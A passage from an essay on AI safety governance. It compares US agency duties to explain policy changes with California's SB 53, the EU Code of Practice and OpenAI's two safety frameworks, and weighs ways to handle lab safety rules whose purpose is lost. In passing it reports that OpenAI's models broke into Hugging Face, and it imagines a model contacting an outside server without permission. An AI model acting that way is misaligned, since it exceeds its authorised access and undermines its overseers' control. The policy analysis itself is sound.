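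The insurers won, but the Court sent the matter back to NHTSA, which could still repeal the requirement if it properly explained why. The department had first formally proposed passive restraints in 1969 and had since issued about 60 notices on the subject. By late 1982, NHTSA thought carmakers could not comply before September 1985.

The second case concerned swearing on television. For decades, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had not treated an isolated expletive as indecent unless the speaker meant it literally. It changed this policy in 2004, after the singer Bono swore at the Golden Globe Awards, and then found two earlier Fox broadcasts indecent, though it imposed no penalty. A federal appeals court ruled against the FCC. The court expected an agency to explain why the original reasons for its old policy were "no longer dispositive", much as Chesterton expected reformers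 to know why a fence was built before removing it.

In *F.C.C. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009), the Supreme Court rejected that requirement by five votes to four. An agency has to show that it knows it is changing its policy and have good reasons for the new one, but it does not have to prove that those reasons are better than the reasons for the old one. It owes a fuller explanation if it contradicts its earlier factual findings or if people have come to rely heavily on the old policy. The Court restated this test in 2025, in a case about applications to sell tobacco products.

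Justice Kennedy joined most of the majority opinion in *Fox* but wrote separately that an agency reversing an earlier determination must explain why it now rejects the considerations behind it. The four dissenters agreed with him on this point, so five of the nine justices supported something closer to Chesterton's principle than the test the Court adopted. Kennedy still thought the FCC had explained itself well enough.

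The American standard is weaker than the veto reading. An agency may repeal a rule whose purpose nobody can discover, as long as it has good reasons for doing without the rule. The standard also differs from the duty to inquire, because judges review the agency's explanation and do not directly review its search. An agency that searched thoroughly but explained nothing would lose in court, while one that never searched might win if the old policy rested on no factual findings and nobody had relied on it.

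Agencies have less trouble with lost rationales than AI developers do. Congress required NHTSA to compile a record of its proceedings when it made a car safety standard, so anyone who later wanted to repeal the standard could consult that record.

In these two cases, NHTSA was loosening a rule and the FCC was tightening one, and an agency has to explain either kind of change. The same requirement for AI safety provisions would help with the ratchet Shire described, in which safety work is easier to add than to remove. If staff have to give a reason when they add a rule, they will add fewer pointless ones, and their successors will know why the rest exist.

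Kennedy traced agencies' duty to explain to their constitutional position, because they use power delegated by Congress. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such delegated power, so a better argument for asking them to explain themselves is that outsiders bear much of the risk when these companies drop a safeguard, as insurers and the people they covered would have if cars had stayed more dangerous.

### What the law requires of AI developers

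The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) created the state's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it at least once a year. A company that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days.

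SB 53 does not define "material" or set any standard for the justification. A company does not have to say why it had the old provision, what evidence it considered, or whether it looked for any. The company can also change the provision up to a month before explaining why, whereas the Court in *State Farm* would not accept reasons that lawyers supplied after the decision.

Only California's attorney general can sue for these penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation, so an insurer in State Farm's position could not bring the case. The Act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. However, a true justification can still give readers almost no information.

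The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), from working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, is stricter. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For every update to their framework, however small, signatories must publish or keep a changelog describing "how and why" they made it. They must also give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming an update.

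The Code also requires some reasons from the start. A signatory has to justify both its criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable and the points at which it runs extra tests. For safeguards, the equivalent passage requires only a high-level description. An editor in 2030 might therefore learn from a framework why the company set a threshold where it did, but not why it requires a particular sign-off above that threshold.

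Elsewhere, the Code explains why companies should document information relevant to serious incidents before any occur. By the time a company learns of an incident, that information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented". The reasons for a safety provision can be lost in the same way, and they are easiest to write down while everyone still knows them.

California took several further steps in 2026, but those reported so far mostly concern other duties. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The break-in had not triggered any of the law's disclosure rules. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor and better secure these models, but its request did not cover how companies explain changes to their frameworks.

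In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), one sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations and the other requires a register of AI auditors by January 2029. The audits they cover examine the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor might therefore check whether a developer had published a justification for every material change, and perhaps whether it had wrongly classed any changes as immaterial.

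Newsom also ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations that month (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Regulators who wanted to fill the gap in SB 53 could start by saying what a justification has to contain.

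### Whether OpenAI's second framework creates a loophole

OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework as the document that SB 53 requires. It promises to publish any material changes to that document, along with its justifications, within 30 days. It will also present the update to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. OpenAI makes no such promise there about the Preparedness Framework, which it still calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

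If OpenAI is right about which document counts, it can change a provision that appears only in the Preparedness Framework without publishing a justification. Some important provisions also appear in the Frontier Governance Framework, which bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable and lists approval by more than one person among the protections for unreleased model weights. To drop either provision, OpenAI would probably have to change that document, which it wrote for regulators.

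Other provisions seem less secure. OpenAI could repeat its unlisted 2025 change to the testing of fine-tuned models without amending the Frontier Governance Framework, which does not specify when testers should fine-tune a model. The requirement for safeguards on a Critical model still in development may be similarly insecure, because the framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has released and covers internal ones only in some cases.

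California's attorney general could dispute OpenAI's reading. SB 53 defines a framework by what it does, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Preparedness Framework appears to fit that definition. OpenAI says the two documents "together describe" its practices, and the newer one refers to the older one for details of how it governs deployment. The Act does not specify whether a company with two qualifying documents may choose which one counts.

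European regulators may see more than the public does. Under the EU Code, the AI Office is entitled to OpenAI's full safety and security framework, and the Frontier Governance Framework is only a public summary of it. OpenAI does not say how much of the Preparedness Framework the full version includes.

There are good reasons to have two documents. The Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek penalties from a company that breaks its own framework, so each promise added to the legal document adds some liability. OpenAI may be more willing to make voluntary promises in a separate document. But it could still promise to explain changes to those provisions, and publishing a complete changelog for the Preparedness Framework would take very little work.

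### Four ways to treat a rule whose reason is gone

These laws require a company to explain certain changes, but they do not specify what to do with a rule that nobody can explain. The company has to choose what happens to such a rule if staff are too busy to deal with it. There are four possible arrangements, which lead to different outcomes.

| Arrangement | What happens if nobody acts | What changes the outcome |
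|---|---|---|
| Keep by default | The rule stays | Someone makes a case for removing it |
| Expire by default | The rule lapses on a set date | Someone makes a case for renewing it |
| Named owner and recorded reason | The rule stays, and one person has to answer for it | The owner finds that the reason no longer applies |
| Suspension with conditions | The rule stays off until a condition is met | A stated event or date brings it back |

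Whether to keep unexplained rules or let them expire depends mainly on what a mistake would cost. Suppose the invented laboratory has 20 such rules, each as expensive as the two-signature rule and each with a 5% chance of preventing an expected loss of $10 million a year. Keeping them all costs $4 million a year. Letting them all expire saves that money but adds an expected loss of $10 million a year.

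Now suppose the 20 rules are more like the one about renaming log files. Each costs $20,000 a year, and if one turns out to matter, the laboratory can find and fix the mistake for $50,000. Keeping all 20 costs $400,000 a year. Letting them expire and restoring the one that matters costs about $70,000 in the first year. A laboratory that used the same default for both groups of rules would either waste a lot of money or take a lot of unnecessary risk.

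Someone would still have to sort the rules by how dangerous they are to remove, which is hard when nobody knows a rule's purpose. Alaska Airlines treated greasing a jackscrew as routine maintenance, though the part's failure could crash a plane. If staff cannot say what the worst consequence of removing a rule would be, they should treat removal as dangerous until they have at least asked people who might know.

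If a rule expires early, say after 18 months, unless someone renews it, the people who wrote it will probably still be around to explain why it should stay. But a manager might renew 60 rules in one meeting without reading them, or a useful rule might lapse while the only person who understands it is on leave. A company can avoid the second problem by setting a deadline for restating the rule's reason instead of an expiry date, and keeping the rule in force if staff miss the deadline.

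Naming an owner for each rule, as Musk does for requirements at his companies, is the best way to keep the reasons for new rules from being forgotten. It helps less when the reason has already been forgotten. If the laboratory's head of security takes over the two-signature rule after a search for its original purpose has failed, they cannot record what the drafters were thinking, but they can record what the second signature does now and how they know. They should label this reason as new, or a later editor will mistake it for the original one.

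A provision's owner also needs a successor, and may have a stake in whether the provision is kept. A head of security, for example, might defend a rule because it gives the security team influence. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists seven officers or groups who may propose updates, and puts the company's legal staff in charge of the process. This makes clear who maintains the document, but someone with a question about one provision would still have to find out whom to ask.

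The airbag rule offers a precedent for suspension. In 1976, the transport secretary, William Coleman, suspended an earlier version because he expected the public to resist it, although he thought the devices were feasible. He set no end date for the suspension and proposed trying the devices in up to 500,000 cars first. Within months of taking office, his successor decided that the trial was unnecessary and issued a new requirement, which ended the suspension before the trial could produce any results.

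A laboratory that suspended the two-signature rule could plan in advance to restore it if a model tried to contact an outside server without permission, if a model with much stronger hacking abilities arrived, or after 90 days unless someone decided otherwise. The 90-day limit is the most reliable condition because it works even if nobody notices a problem. Suspension is still a poor choice for this rule, since even a one-month trial would lose more on average than it saved.

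### Reasons that say nothing

Companies can satisfy a duty to explain with boilerplate. The laboratory might write that it had "streamlined network approvals to reflect current best practice". A reader could not check that sentence or learn from it what the second signature had been for. If every change came with a sentence like this, the duty would itself become safety clutter, because staff would be filling in a form that nobody reads.

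*State Farm* offers a partial answer, because the Court refused to accept a stock phrase about uncertainty. But that worked because somebody could sue, and because the judges read the explanation closely and had the power to reject it. Even then, they split five to four on whether part of NHTSA's explanation was good enough. SB 53 states no test for the attorney general to apply, and its ban on misleading statements does little against vagueness.

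Regulators could make boilerplate harder to write by asking specific questions. What harm was the provision meant to prevent? If the company does not know, where did it look? What evidence suggests that the provision is no longer needed, and what protects against the harm now? The laboratory could answer that it had searched its tickets and written to three former employees without learning the provision's purpose. It could add that the first signatory had caught all 150 planted requests and that monitoring now covers nights. An outsider could disagree with that answer, and an engineer reading it five years later would know what to check if the monitoring changed.

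Companies could still give misleading answers, and answering takes time. Requiring answers for the log files would be silly. But for a provision that guards against severe harm, an hour or two of writing is little extra work compared with the search for its purpose.

Even a thin explanation is more useful to critics than silence. When OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its criteria for tracked dangers, outsiders could read the criteria and argue about which one persuasion failed to meet. They had much less to argue with when the company narrowed its tests on fine-tuned models without saying why.

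### Whether a duty to explain makes companies promise less

A more serious objection follows from Karnofsky's remark that he would have aimed lower in 2023 if he had expected people to treat the policy as fixed. If commitments are very hard to remove, companies will avoid making ambitious ones. A drafter who expects every loosening to look dishonourable has good reason to leave out anything that might prove unworkable, including provisions that would probably have worked.

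This matters most in a field where people are still guessing what works. Karnofsky says binding commitments were harder to get right than he had thought. A bad one can take staff away from more useful safety work, encourage them to satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose, and turn colleagues against safety rules in general. If fear of being stuck with a rule stops companies from trying it, regulators may have fewer tested practices to adopt.

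The evidence for this deterrent effect is weak. Karnofsky is describing what he would have done in other circumstances, and as an Anthropic employee he has an interest in the answer. But the argument is plausible and a strong objection to the veto reading, because a company that could never remove a rule after losing the reason for it would be foolish to adopt many experimental rules.

This objection is much weaker against a duty to explain. People can hardly judge each revision on its merits, as Karnofsky wants, unless the company gives its reasons. Publishing an explanation must also have been a small part of the year's work that went into version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.

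SB 53's penalties for breaking a framework could discourage ambitious commitments more than its duty to justify changes does. But a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face one. Public criticism is probably a bigger deterrent, and companies would face it with or without a legal duty to explain changes.

A duty to explain can also help the people who have to explain. Karnofsky found this when he worked on Anthropic's 2025 report to its board and the public about its ASL-3 safeguards. Staff had to collect information from many parts of the company, which gave them a better idea of which safeguards the case depended on and where the worst weaknesses were.

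Afterwards, Karnofsky believes, staff were more reluctant to weaken the filters because they would have to explain the change in the next update. Nobody who still wanted a change had to win a lawsuit or prove the old arrangement was useless.

He does not say how many changes staff abandoned for this reason, or whether some of them were harmless. A duty to explain could discourage an engineer from removing a useless rule simply because explanations are tedious to write. But his account is direct evidence about real decisions, unlike his argument about deterrence, which concerns a policy that nobody wrote.

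The safeguards report seems to have worked because staff thought about the explanation before they made a change, had an earlier version to compare with, and expected informed people to read the next one. SB 53's 30-day deadline could have a similar effect on published frameworks if companies expect the attorney general, journalists or researchers to read their justifications. It will do little for exemptions and filter settings, because a company can change many of those without modifying its framework.

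The public is often the wrong audience for a laboratory's reasons for changing an internal rule. If a laboratory announced that it no longer required a second signature and explained which monitoring it now relied on, it would help anyone who wanted to get around that monitoring. For a similar reason, SB 53 lets companies redact details that would endanger their security from the documents they publish, provided they keep the unredacted information for five years.

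The engineer should therefore explain the proposal to someone inside the laboratory who can refuse it and does not benefit from faster approvals. The head of security could be that person, but someone outside both teams would be better, since the security team may want to keep the rule for its own reasons. The reviewer should see the explanation before the laboratory removes the rule, and the laboratory should keep a copy for as long as it connects unreleased models to the internet.
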